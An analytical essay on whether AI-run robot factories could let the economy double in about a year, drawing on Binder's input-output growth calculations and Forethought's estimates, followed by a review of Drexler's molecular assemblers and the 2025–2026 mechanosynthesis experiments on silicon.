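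The other approach is to ask how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and twice as productively as the average person could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

However, that price assumes the robot's maker can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every two years, the maker would have to recover that cost in two years, making this part of the robot's cost five times as high. In two years a robot would produce output worth nearly five times its own cost, so Davidson and Hadshar think a two-year doubling is about affordable. They then shorten the doubling time to a year or less because AI could also do the design and management that people now do. They give this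 method less weight than the other. Their conclusion varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to a few years at the end of the appendix.

The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a shorter payback time of six weeks. Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year, which is close to Forethought's figure. His payback time is shorter almost entirely because he puts the robot's price at $30,000, assuming that companies will make robots in numbers similar to cars. Nobody has yet made a robot that can do this work at either price. But even a $100,000 robot that worked at a third of a person's speed would pay for itself in about 14 months running nonstop.

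Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half altogether, the three after that nine months, and so on. The number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something would have to stop this before then. Davidson and Hadshar base their maximum speed on living things, and suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days.

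### The von Neumann growth rate

A robot's payback time measures only one part of the economy. A robot that earns back its price in six weeks cannot double in number in six weeks if the steel and motors for the next robot aren't available. Binder's method includes all of these supplies at once:

1. It starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. For each dollar of aluminium, for instance, they show how many dollars of electricity and ore the smelters use up.
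2. It adds the machines and buildings that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. It replaces all the workers with robots and computers, which industry also has to produce.
4. It puts all output back into production, with nothing left for people to consume.

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which every industry can then grow together. In symbols, it is the largest *g* for which

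*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *A* gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and *K* gives the capital stock that each unit of yearly output needs. The equation means that everything the economy makes goes into current production, replacement or expansion.

An economy with only two industries, machines and steel, is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that:

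- making 100 machines a year takes 50 installed machines and uses up 50 tonnes of steel;
- making 50 tonnes of steel a year takes 75 installed machines;
- a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

The economy therefore has 125 machines and makes 100 new ones a year. It needs 12.5 of these as replacements, which leaves 87.5 for expansion. The von Neumann growth rate is 87.5/125, or 0.70 a year, and the doubling time is 0.69/0.70, or almost exactly a year.

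That rate depends on having the right mix of machines. If 110 of the 125 were in steelmaking and 15 in machine making, the economy would produce 30 new machines a year. After replacements, 17.5 would be left, so the economy would grow at 14% a year, with most of its steel capacity idle. If it put nearly all the new machines into machine making, it would approach the faster rate after a while. The von Neumann growth rate therefore applies to an economy that already has the right proportions, which today's economy lacks.

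### Results for the American economy

Binder finds that American production methods from 2017 give a von Neumann growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling time of about 10.5 months, if plants run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops. His calculations for other rich countries give similar results.

He then makes the assumptions less favourable. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

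| Assumption | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers do the work, at a cost | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to come into use, and new buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume some of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Growth depends surprisingly little on the cost of robots and computers. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would still double in 18 months. Under Binder's central cost assumptions, robot making accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction makes up almost 20%, compared with about 5% today, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with about 1%.

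Construction delays matter more, especially in a fast-growing economy. Suppose that capital would grow at a rate *r* if it could start work immediately, but has to wait *T* years. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gT*).

With *r* at 0.8, a half-year delay reduces growth to 0.59 and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.38. Doubling *r* to 1.6 would raise growth only to 0.54 with the two-year delay, so making machines more productive would not help much unless builders also worked faster. Most factories take one or two years to build, but the average delay is about half that because builders install some materials near the end.

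Metals would probably not run short soon enough to matter much. Growing industries would have to mine poorer ores, but Binder estimates that this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large with current methods would use most of what remains. There is enough coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity at the costs projected for 2030, nuclear power would allow growth of 0.50 a year. Solar power with four hours of battery storage would allow 0.45, though that much storage would not last through the night.

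Growth slows roughly in proportion to the share of output that people consume. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, before allowing for delays and depletion. Reinvesting that much would be a large change, since Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. He argues that people invest so little today partly because extra factories would have no one to work in them.

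### Starting from today's economy

The American economy is badly balanced for rapid growth, like the one in the two-industry example, because it has plenty of houses, shops and offices but makes too few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the fastest transition from the 2017 economy to a fast-growing one. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Generation grows slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital, whereas machinery makers start from a small base and could double their output within months.

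The prices of physical goods would rise at first, because companies building automated factories would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and human employment in manufacturing could increase for a while. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

The size of the seed matters less than one might expect. Suppose that investors put a fixed share *s* of today's output into a separate robot economy that grows at rate *g* and reinvests everything it makes. If an economy needs capital worth *k* years of its output, the robot economy will match today's after

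*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g* years.

With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, this takes about four and a half years if investors put in 13% of output, about the share Americans spend on buildings and equipment, including housing. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes twelve and a half years, so investing 130 times less adds only eight years. But the formula assumes that even a tiny robot economy can make everything it needs in the right proportions. NASA's lunar factory team could not show this for a 100-tonne seed, and a small robot economy on Earth would probably have to buy chips and many other parts from human industry for years.

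### Faster growth from older methods

Today's production methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and capital is cheap. In an automated economy, labor would be cheap and capital expensive, so other methods might suit it better. Binder estimates that methods people already use, or have used in the past, could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

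The most certain saving comes from removing things that exist only for people, such as offices and drivers' cabs. With fast construction, this alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. An automated economy could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If output doubles every year, the economy grows a billionfold in 30 years, so the later years of a machine that lasts that long contribute almost nothing to growth. Building more machines now and replacing them earlier would be better. How much cheaper they could be is very uncertain, because Binder's upper limits are engineering estimates by Anthropic's Claude, not based on measurements.

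Old factory designs could be useful too. American companies have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, and as a result the von Neumann growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne of steel, so it would be the better design if robots were cheap.

Binder tested this by letting his model choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for goods similar enough to compare. Growth reached 1.12 a year when he included only the goods he could compare best, such as those the tables measure in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removed what exists only for people. Including less comparable goods and his other savings raised it to between 1.69 and 1.84. I put much more weight on 1.12, because the larger figures require comparing products that have changed a great deal. Robots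 and computers still have to be made with 2017 methods, but much of heavy industry would grow faster with less advanced manufacturing than we have now.

A reader who had made his own rough estimate also suggested building smaller machines. Many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales, and he calculated that machines a fifth of the usual size could double in about five weeks. They would make tiny products at first but could later build full-sized machinery. He acknowledged that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not scale this way.

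### How fast energy supply could grow

Energy would probably limit an automated economy before most other things did. Without the things that exist only for people, the economy in Binder's model grows at 1.15 a year using today's mix of energy. Switching to electricity from today's large solar farms lowers this to 0.48, so the economy doubles in about 17 months instead of seven. The solar power industry would need almost 1.6 years to replace itself, so no economy that depended on it could grow faster than the inverse of that, about 0.64 a year.

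Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it for decades. An economy that doubled every few weeks would have little use for panels that last that long, so the proposed system is designed to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that machines unroll on the ground, with layers of perovskite (a crystalline material that absorbs light well) half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry power up to 1,000 kilometres.

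The system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy needed to make its own materials, so on that basis the energy supply could double in about seven days. Including the energy to build the factories raises this to 13 days, and including processing and construction time raises it to 16. Slow transport between factories could lengthen it further, but the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across several versions of the design.

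None of this requires molecular machinery, though some of the technology is unproven. Nobody mass-produces panels with two perovskite layers, and one catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run short at around 100 terawatts, which is two or three doublings of the world's current power use. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and might design panels without caesium.

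The calculation sets a limit for energy supply and doesn't show that a whole economy could double in weeks. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium cable. In the same model, making energy free raises the whole economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. For the whole economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign most other industries as drastically as the solar power system, and nobody has worked out how to do that.

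### Could AI do all the work?

All of these growth rates assume that AI can replace every worker needed for production. Binder argues that this follows if AI can do every job that people now do remotely. Some of those jobs require fast reactions and a good understanding of space and physical objects, and an AI system with those skills could use them to control a robot. Machines can already do skilled work when a person controls them. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since done underwater construction and surgery through machines.

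This is good evidence that robot bodies are not the main obstacle for many jobs, but weaker evidence about cost and reliability. A surgeon can use a remote-controlled arm in a clean room with assistants nearby, but a robot mechanic would have to crawl around an old machine, feel for a loose connection and decide what to try next. AI systems that could do every remote job might well learn to do this too, but they would probably need better robot hands and a lot of practice on real machines. Factories in 2026 still need people for much of this work, and nobody knows how long that will remain true.

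Binder argues that if AI could do only 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers it freed could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. That is about 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, engineers would have more than four years to automate the last task.

I think this reply works well if the remaining task is easy to learn, but less well if the task is installing lithography machines, which most former office workers could not do without years of training. The remaining tasks are also likely to be among the hardest, since companies would presumably have automated the easier ones first. And while people were still doing them, production would depend on human workers even if it was growing very fast. A 20-fold expansion with people doing one task in 20 would therefore count against the growth claim but not against the production claim.

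### Bottlenecks inside the tables

NASA's team needed a list of every part to show that its factory was closed. An industrial economy already contains the factories that make its parts, except for those it imports. A calculation based on copying the whole economy therefore doesn't need such a list, but the economy is an enormous thing to copy.

The tables also combine many products in each industry. The calculation treats a million dollars of one product as interchangeable with a million dollars of any other in the same category, so it could miss a shortage of reducers if their category of machinery was growing quickly overall. The figures for capital are coarser still, because official statistics report them for only about 70 groups of industries, and the model of the transition uses 71. Binder, commenting as djbinder, accepted that a larger sector could hide a chip bottleneck in this way,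 though he doubted that there was one. He also accepted that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed.

Imports cause a similar problem. The United States buys its most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands and many of its chips from Taiwan. Binder's model has no foreign trade, so it in effect treats such goods as if they were made with the methods of the closest American industry. This may get the cost roughly right but leave out how few companies know how to do the work.

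Like the shortage of chips, these bottlenecks would probably delay growth more than they would reduce its final speed. But the one-year doubling time describes an economy that has already adjusted its proportions, so it is a poor guide to the first few years, when shortages of particular parts would matter most.

### Why economists expect less

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. One well-known estimate, by a Nobel laureate, is that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. The disagreement is largely about what AI will be able to do, and economists who assume full automation often reach conclusions closer to Binder's. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review several kinds of growth model and find that fully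 automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automating research.

Full automation would remove the limit on the number of workers. In standard models, a country with a fixed workforce gains less and less from each additional machine, so it needs new ideas to keep growing. If it can manufacture workers as well as machines, it can roughly double its output by doubling both, without new ideas.

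Other economists think automation will be too gradual for this. Jones and Tonetti argue that AI will speed up growth only slowly because of "weak links", tasks that hold back the rest of production until machines can do them too. If making a car takes 20 steps and machines speed up 19 of them enormously, the remaining step still limits how fast cars can be made. One weakness of their historical evidence is that it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks companies had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". But they are right that the path to full automation matters, and Binder's growth rates mostly begin after automation is complete.

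In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They took the possibility seriously but thought high confidence in either direction was unwarranted, which still seems reasonable. The input-output calculations have since made it harder to argue that ordinary machinery reproduces too slowly, but they don't show how long the last difficult jobs will take to automate.

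Part of the disagreement may also be about what to measure. Binder forecasts physical output and does not try to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP). If robots made steel and machinery extremely cheap, people might spend most of their money on things that remained expensive, such as land or care from another person. Measured GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of factories. The growth claim depends on the number of factories.

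### Possible but not necessarily likely

Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is, a criticism made in a note accompanying a cross-posted copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with him. The von Neumann growth rate is a maximum for a given set of methods, and to get close to it, owners would have to keep reinvesting most of what their machines produced. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push owners to do this, and he thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion by only a few years. Governments might still decide to hold it back.

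However, the complaint matters less to the question of whether advanced manufacturing is a prerequisite. One way for machines to produce more machines quickly without new manufacturing technology would be enough to show that it isn't, even if people never chose to use it. Binder and Forethought have made a good case that ordinary factories could do this if AI and robots could do all the work. The main uncertainty is whether they could, and a molecular assembler would also need capable AI to design and control it.

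## Drexler's molecular assemblers and nanofactories

An economy of ordinary robot factories might eventually double in about a year. Molecular assemblers, if they worked as the American engineer K. Eric Drexler hoped, could double in about a quarter of an hour. They would build things directly from small molecules, without first needing gearboxes or lithography machines. Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has built an assembler. If assemblers are possible, they might also make the computer chips that are hard for ordinary factories to produce without outside help.

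### What Drexler proposed

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide. Chemists can choose the ingredients and the temperature, but they usually can't make a particular molecule react at a particular spot. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against the chosen spot, so the machine's position determines where the new bond forms.

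Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that people could gain this ability by learning to design proteins. Designed proteins could form machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision, and that machinery could build other devices, including computers, without the obstacles facing conventional chip making. In a 1988 note, Drexler reported that protein design had progressed substantially compared with predicting how natural proteins fold.

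In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes an assembler with about a million atoms and as many as 10,000 moving parts. It looks like a box with a stubby arm 100 atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape that controls the arm's movements and tool changes, while conveyors bring molecules for energy and building material. The tape does the same job as the stored description in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine.

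Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler's *Engines of Creation* uses the phrase "universal assembler" only in a section heading, and that it says assemblers could not build every structure that could exist. For example, some structures might be stable when finished but fall apart halfway through construction.

A machine that places a billion atoms has to make very few mistakes. *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book, treats the arm as a stiff spring that heat causes to tremble. The typical size of the tremble is

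σ = √(*k*_B*T* / *k*_s),

where *T* is the temperature, *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *k*_s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose the next possible site for a reaction is 0.25 nanometres away. The arm would have to stray by half that distance, about six times σ, to hit the wrong site, which would happen roughly once in a billion attempts. Doubling the stiffness would reduce this to less than once in 10¹⁷. This is one reason why Drexler favoured very stiff materials such as diamond. But the formula covers only errors of position, and an arm in exactly the right place can still cause the wrong reaction.

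To make large products, assemblers would build small blocks, larger machines would join these into bigger blocks, and so on. Freitas and Merkle call this convergent assembly and quote Drexler's estimate that it would take ten levels to get from molecules to a car if each part consisted of a thousand smaller ones. This seems about right, since a car has between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ atoms and ten levels would allow for 10³⁰.

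Building in blocks could also help with errors. If one placement in 10,000 went wrong, a billion-atom machine would have about 100,000 faults, but about 90% of its thousand-atom blocks would have none. The system could discard the faulty blocks if it could recognise them and join the good ones without making new mistakes.

*Engines of Creation* described replicators floating in a liquid, but Drexler later preferred the nanofactory, a desktop-sized box in which molecular machines stay fixed in place and pass their products along. No machine in it would need to copy itself, as long as the whole factory could make the parts for another factory. The fixed design would also avoid most of the danger of replicators escaping and multiplying.

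### Why small machines copy themselves faster

If machines of all sizes move at the same speed, the time a machine takes to process its own mass is proportional to its length. An arm a tenth as long can make ten times as many movements per second because each movement is a tenth as far. Each movement carries a part a tenth as wide, with a thousandth of the mass, so the small arm handles a hundredth as much material per second. But the arm itself weighs a thousandth as much, so it can process its own mass in a tenth of the time.

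A human arm can flap up and down several times a second. Drexler reasoned that an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter, so it could move about fifty million times as often. He assumed only a million movements a second, which is about as fast as the quickest enzymes process molecules. At the scale of a human arm, that is equivalent to one movement a minute.

Another reason to expect small machines to be fast, according to Forethought, is that they have more surface area for their mass and can therefore take in material more quickly.

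The advantage depends on the whole machine being small. A one-kilogram instrument that placed one carbon atom every second would need more than a million trillion years to place its own mass in atoms. Existing microscopes that move single atoms are roughly this slow relative to their mass, so they gain nothing from the scaling argument until they can build something much smaller than themselves.

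Freitas and Merkle argue that replication speed would also determine whether anyone paid for self-replicating machinery. If skilled people had to operate a large seed remotely for 2 to 20 years while it grew, it might be nearly obsolete before it made anything to sell. A replicator that copied itself every 1,000 seconds could increase capacity a millionfold in 20 doublings, which would take about five and a half hours. (Freitas and Merkle give 200,000 seconds, which seems to be ten times too long.) Their commercial argument is weaker if robot factories can double in about a year, since companies already wait several years for new chip plants.

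### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

An assembler alone cannot copy itself, so Drexler's replicator adds extra arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. He estimated the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for one replicator to make 36 copies at 1,000 seconds each. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles 36 times and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. A replicator with a billion carbon atoms weighs 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all of them together would weigh about as much as a grain of sand.

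The next ten hours would be much harder to sustain. The table assumes that placing each atom releases 2 electronvolts of heat, which is plausible for a reaction that strongly favours its product:

| Time | Doublings | Total mass | Heat released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams | 0.02 watts |
| 14 hours | 50 | 23 grams | 360 watts |
| 18 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes | 24 megawatts |
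| 21 hours | 76 | 1,500 tonnes | 24 gigawatts |

Drexler's claim that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day is therefore correct as arithmetic. But by then they would be producing about 16 kilowatts of heat per kilogram, which would have to be removed before they overheated. Three hours later, they would release as much heat as about eight large nuclear power stations, each of which gives off roughly three times as much heat as it delivers in electricity. Slower copying would make cooling far easier. If the replicators doubled once a day, they would produce under 200 watts per kilogram and still grow hundreds of times faster than an economy that doubled every year.

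The replicators would also need a rapidly growing supply of the right molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe a later version of the design that sits in a special chemical bath, takes in fuel and raw materials, and builds in an internal vacuum. Ordinary chemical plants would have to make the bath at first. In terms of closure, such a replicator makes all its own parts but imports its materials, so growth would stop if deliveries stopped.

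Instructions are easier to supply. The replicators could carry them on a tape, as in the book, or receive each step from an outside computer. Using an outside computer would reduce the machinery needed in each copy, but no copy could then work on its own.

### How fast living things double

Living things show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. Forethought uses them to estimate how fast a robot population could eventually double. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations can double in about six weeks. A population that doubled every six weeks would grow about 400-fold in a year.

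Forethought is cautious about the bacteria comparison because such simple organisms might be unable to build up to complex machines. Fruit flies have brains but are weak, so rats are the most conservative comparison. Forethought also suggests that fast replicators might produce a useful economy if built-in instincts made them switch from copying themselves to making more complex machines, or if AI systems gave them instructions.

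Bacteria and rats copy themselves quickly, but neither makes anything like the range of products an industrial system does. A rat makes other rats and a few simple structures. A species that also had to make steel, motors and computers would probably take much longer to double. Biology therefore shows that fast copying is possible, but it is weak evidence of how fast a whole industrial system could copy itself.

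The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a related argument in 1994, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*. No bacterium is self-sufficient, because each depends on the food web around it. The simplest organism that can supply itself may be a lichen, which reproduces slowly. Szabo suspected a basic trade-off between how fast a replicator reproduces and the range of things it can make for itself. If so, very short doubling times would require a rich supply of ready-made ingredients, as in Drexler's chemical bath, and the industry that made those ingredients might double much more slowly.

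### The debate over the chemistry

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001, he argued that an assembler would need to control several atoms around each reaction, and that the "fingers" needed to do this would not fit because they would also be made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the tool and not come off.

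Drexler and his colleagues replied that assemblers would not need fingers to grip individual atoms. A tool could carry a small reactive molecule and press it into place, and the molecule would detach from the tool if the bonds were chosen suitably. Ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already join molecules in a programmed order without such fingers.

In a 2003 print debate with Drexler, Smalley argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things. He doubted that anything similar could make a silicon crystal, for example. Drexler said his machines would rely on mechanical positioning and would not need water or enzymes.

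Chemists have since built simple programmable molecular machines. In 2013, David Leigh's group made a molecular ring that moves along a thread, collects amino acids in order and joins them. In 2017, the group made a molecular arm that can produce any of four versions of a molecule. Both machines are good evidence that programmed assembly is not limited to biology, but they work in solution and make small molecules, so they do not show whether an assembler could make stiff solids.

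Szabo also objected to self-copying in particular. Using only diamond-like parts simplifies design because it leaves fewer possible arrangements, but perhaps no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice. Cells do copy themselves, but they use a far wider range of materials, so they don't show that a diamond-like assembler could. Designers could use more atoms, add other elements, or leave control and fuel processing to outside equipment. These changes weaken the objection, but nobody has produced a complete design that refutes it.

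*Nanosystems* is more convincing about physics than about whether people could build the machines. According to *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that criticises some of Drexler's other work, little in the book is likely to be very wrong. The US National Research Council reviewed the book's technical arguments in 2006 and did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible, but found that nobody could reliably predict such systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory.

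For a long time there were few such experiments, and most research on diamond mechanosynthesis used computer simulations. In a 2006 simulation, for instance, a tool that used germanium could place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond at room temperature, but a silicon version worked only when cold. When the blogger titotal surveyed this research in 2023, the lack of laboratory demonstrations was a major reason for scepticism. That is still a fair objection to claims about diamond, but there has been progress on silicon.

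### What experiments have achieved

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. In 1989, IBM researchers used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name. Xenon sticks only weakly to metal, so arranging the atoms did not involve making strong chemical bonds. In 2003, a Japanese team used mechanical force to remove and replace single silicon atoms. But researchers usually do not know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes such reactions hard to repeat.

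*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, avoided this problem by reversing the usual arrangement. The probe ends in a flat silicon crystal tens of nanometres across, which is the building site. Tall molecules stand on the surface below, and each acts as a sharp tip pointing upwards. As the probe passes over a molecule, the microscope produces an image of the building site. The operators can use one molecule to change the site and then a fresh one to inspect the result.

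Each of these molecular tools has three legs, a small cage and a pair of carbon atoms on top, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe:

1. The operators raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the end of the tool.
2. They line this atom up with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
3. They bring the probe 0.2 nanometres closer, pull it back and scan it for changes.
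4. If nothing has happened, they try again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.

The hydrogen atom bonds more strongly to carbon than to silicon, but an energy barrier keeps it in place when the probe is farther away. Moving the probe closer removes the barrier, so the reaction can happen even at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to add material. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to leave two reactive sites, then pressed the tool's carbon pair against the sites and pulled away, which broke the bond between the carbon and the tool. The largest pattern they made was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added carbon to pairs already in place, which produced chains of four atoms that nobody had reported before.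 The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

The tool was less predictable on bare silicon, where it sometimes left its carbon behind and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, replaced the germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon and gave the tool shorter legs. The new tool removed silicon every time. They used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms one after another, and showed that they could also pick up a stray atom left by a mistake.

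The success rates, from all three papers, are:

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
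| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| The same operation, less cold | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

These results count against the strong version of Smalley's objection, because the tools release their carbon and work in a vacuum without enzymes. Crowding may still be a problem, since the success rate on prepared silicon was lowest for chains built next to an existing one. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may sometimes bond to the wrong chain, or that the new chain may join its neighbour. But 32 attempts are too few to be sure that crowding caused the lower rate.

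The calculation about trembling arms also doesn't cover every cause of failure. At 4 kelvin, heat causes very little movement, yet several per cent of attempts still failed. In 9 of 351 attempts at building carbon structures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of leaving its carbon. Cowie and colleagues list the tool's flexibility and imperfect positioning as possible causes. A stiffer tool might therefore help, as might a better choice of chemistry.

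All three papers are preprints from one company that hopes to sell this technology. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted molecular manufacturing for decades, worked on all three. Blue and colleagues say the data behind their paper are the company's intellectual property and therefore not public. The team identified most of its products by comparing microscope images with simulations. The images were consistent over hundreds of attempts, which makes the main results fairly credible, but independent replication would make them much more credible.

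### How far this is from an assembler

The largest carbon pattern had 18 atoms, while Drexler's assembler would have a million and his replicator a billion. The existing patterns are also flat arrangements and short chains on a surface, but an assembler would need bearings, motors and a moving arm.

Reliability is a bigger problem than the number of atoms might suggest. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps that make two neighbouring chains gives a 70% chance that all four succeed. At 97% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake would be less than one in ten trillion. Removing silicon is more reliable, but 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2%. Unless the system could repair mistakes along the way, it would need a failure rate closer to one in a thousand to build a useful share of thousand-atom blocks correctly.

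Each tool also works only once. Chemists make the tool molecules in advance, and each delivers a single carbon pair, so the operators need a new molecule for the next pair. An assembler would have to reload its tools and eventually make new ones. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of nine tools made of hydrogen, carbon and germanium that could, according to their calculations, reload and rebuild the whole set. This would be a kind of closure at the level of tools, but nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory.

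### Building the first one

An assembler might be good at building other assemblers, but the first one has to be built in a laboratory that has none. This bootstrapping problem is a more serious version of the problem of building the seed for NASA's lunar factory, because the NASA team could have bought most of the machines it needed.

Suppose a microscope could place one carbon pair per minute, which would be fast for a method that requires a scan after every attempt. Placing the million atoms of Drexler's basic assembler would take almost a year of nonstop work, and placing the billion atoms of his replicator would take about 950 years. A thousand microscopes could place the replicator's atoms in about a year, though someone would still have to join the parts. Slow placement alone would therefore not make a first assembler impossible. But at a 97% success rate, about one in 33 placements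 would fail, so building even the smaller machine would require a dependable way to find and fix thousands of errors.

People might not have to build Drexler's design directly. They could make a simple molecular device only slightly better at placing molecules than a microscope, use it to make a better one, and continue from there. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, wrote that any of several different approaches might work, but that researchers still had to find out how much effort each would take and how well the resulting factory would perform. Designed proteins are one alternative, with the advantage that cells can already make them.

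Past forecasts were too optimistic. In the early 1990s, Drexler said that major applications within fifteen years would not be surprising. More than thirty years later, researchers are placing carbon atoms in pairs. The slow progress may mean that the problem is very hard, or that few people have worked on it. One of the larger public grants for mechanosynthesis, from a British research council in 2008, was only £1.5 million over six years, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* similarly argues that the timetable depends heavily on which research people choose to pursue. If neglect is the main reason for slow progress, large numbers of AIs working on the problem could speed it up considerably.

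### How much design could replace experiment

AI systems could do the design work without any new equipment, so it matters how much of the problem is design. The recent experiments give some evidence that design is most of the problem and some evidence that it isn't.

In the original tool, the carbon pair sits between two bonds of almost equal strength. Blue and colleagues calculated 5.213 electronvolts for the bond to the tool's germanium atom and 5.184 for the new bond to silicon. The difference is too small for the calculation to show reliably which bond would break, so the team had to find out by experiment. The carbon nearly always stayed behind on prepared silicon, but only about half the time on bare silicon.

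For the new tool, they calculated a much stronger bond of 5.488 electronvolts between the carbon pair and the cage. They expected the tool to keep its carbon and pull out silicon, and it did so all 163 times. Calculation therefore seems to predict the results well when the energy differences are large. Designers can look for tools and reactions with large differences, and AI systems could search far more candidates than people can. The 2006 simulations of carbon placement took over 100,000 hours of processor time, which a modern data centre could supply in an afternoon.

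Even a good search would not remove the need for experiments. Cowie and colleagues repeatedly produced one unwanted structure that they could explain in two ways, and they concluded that more work was needed to tell which was right. A full assembler would involve many more reactions in more crowded places, and each could have side effects that a simulation missed. Laboratories would still have to look for these, however quickly AI did the design. To go much faster, AI systems would also have to run many microscopes in parallel and learn more from each attempt. This could probably save a lot of time, but nobody can say whether the remaining work would take two years or twenty.

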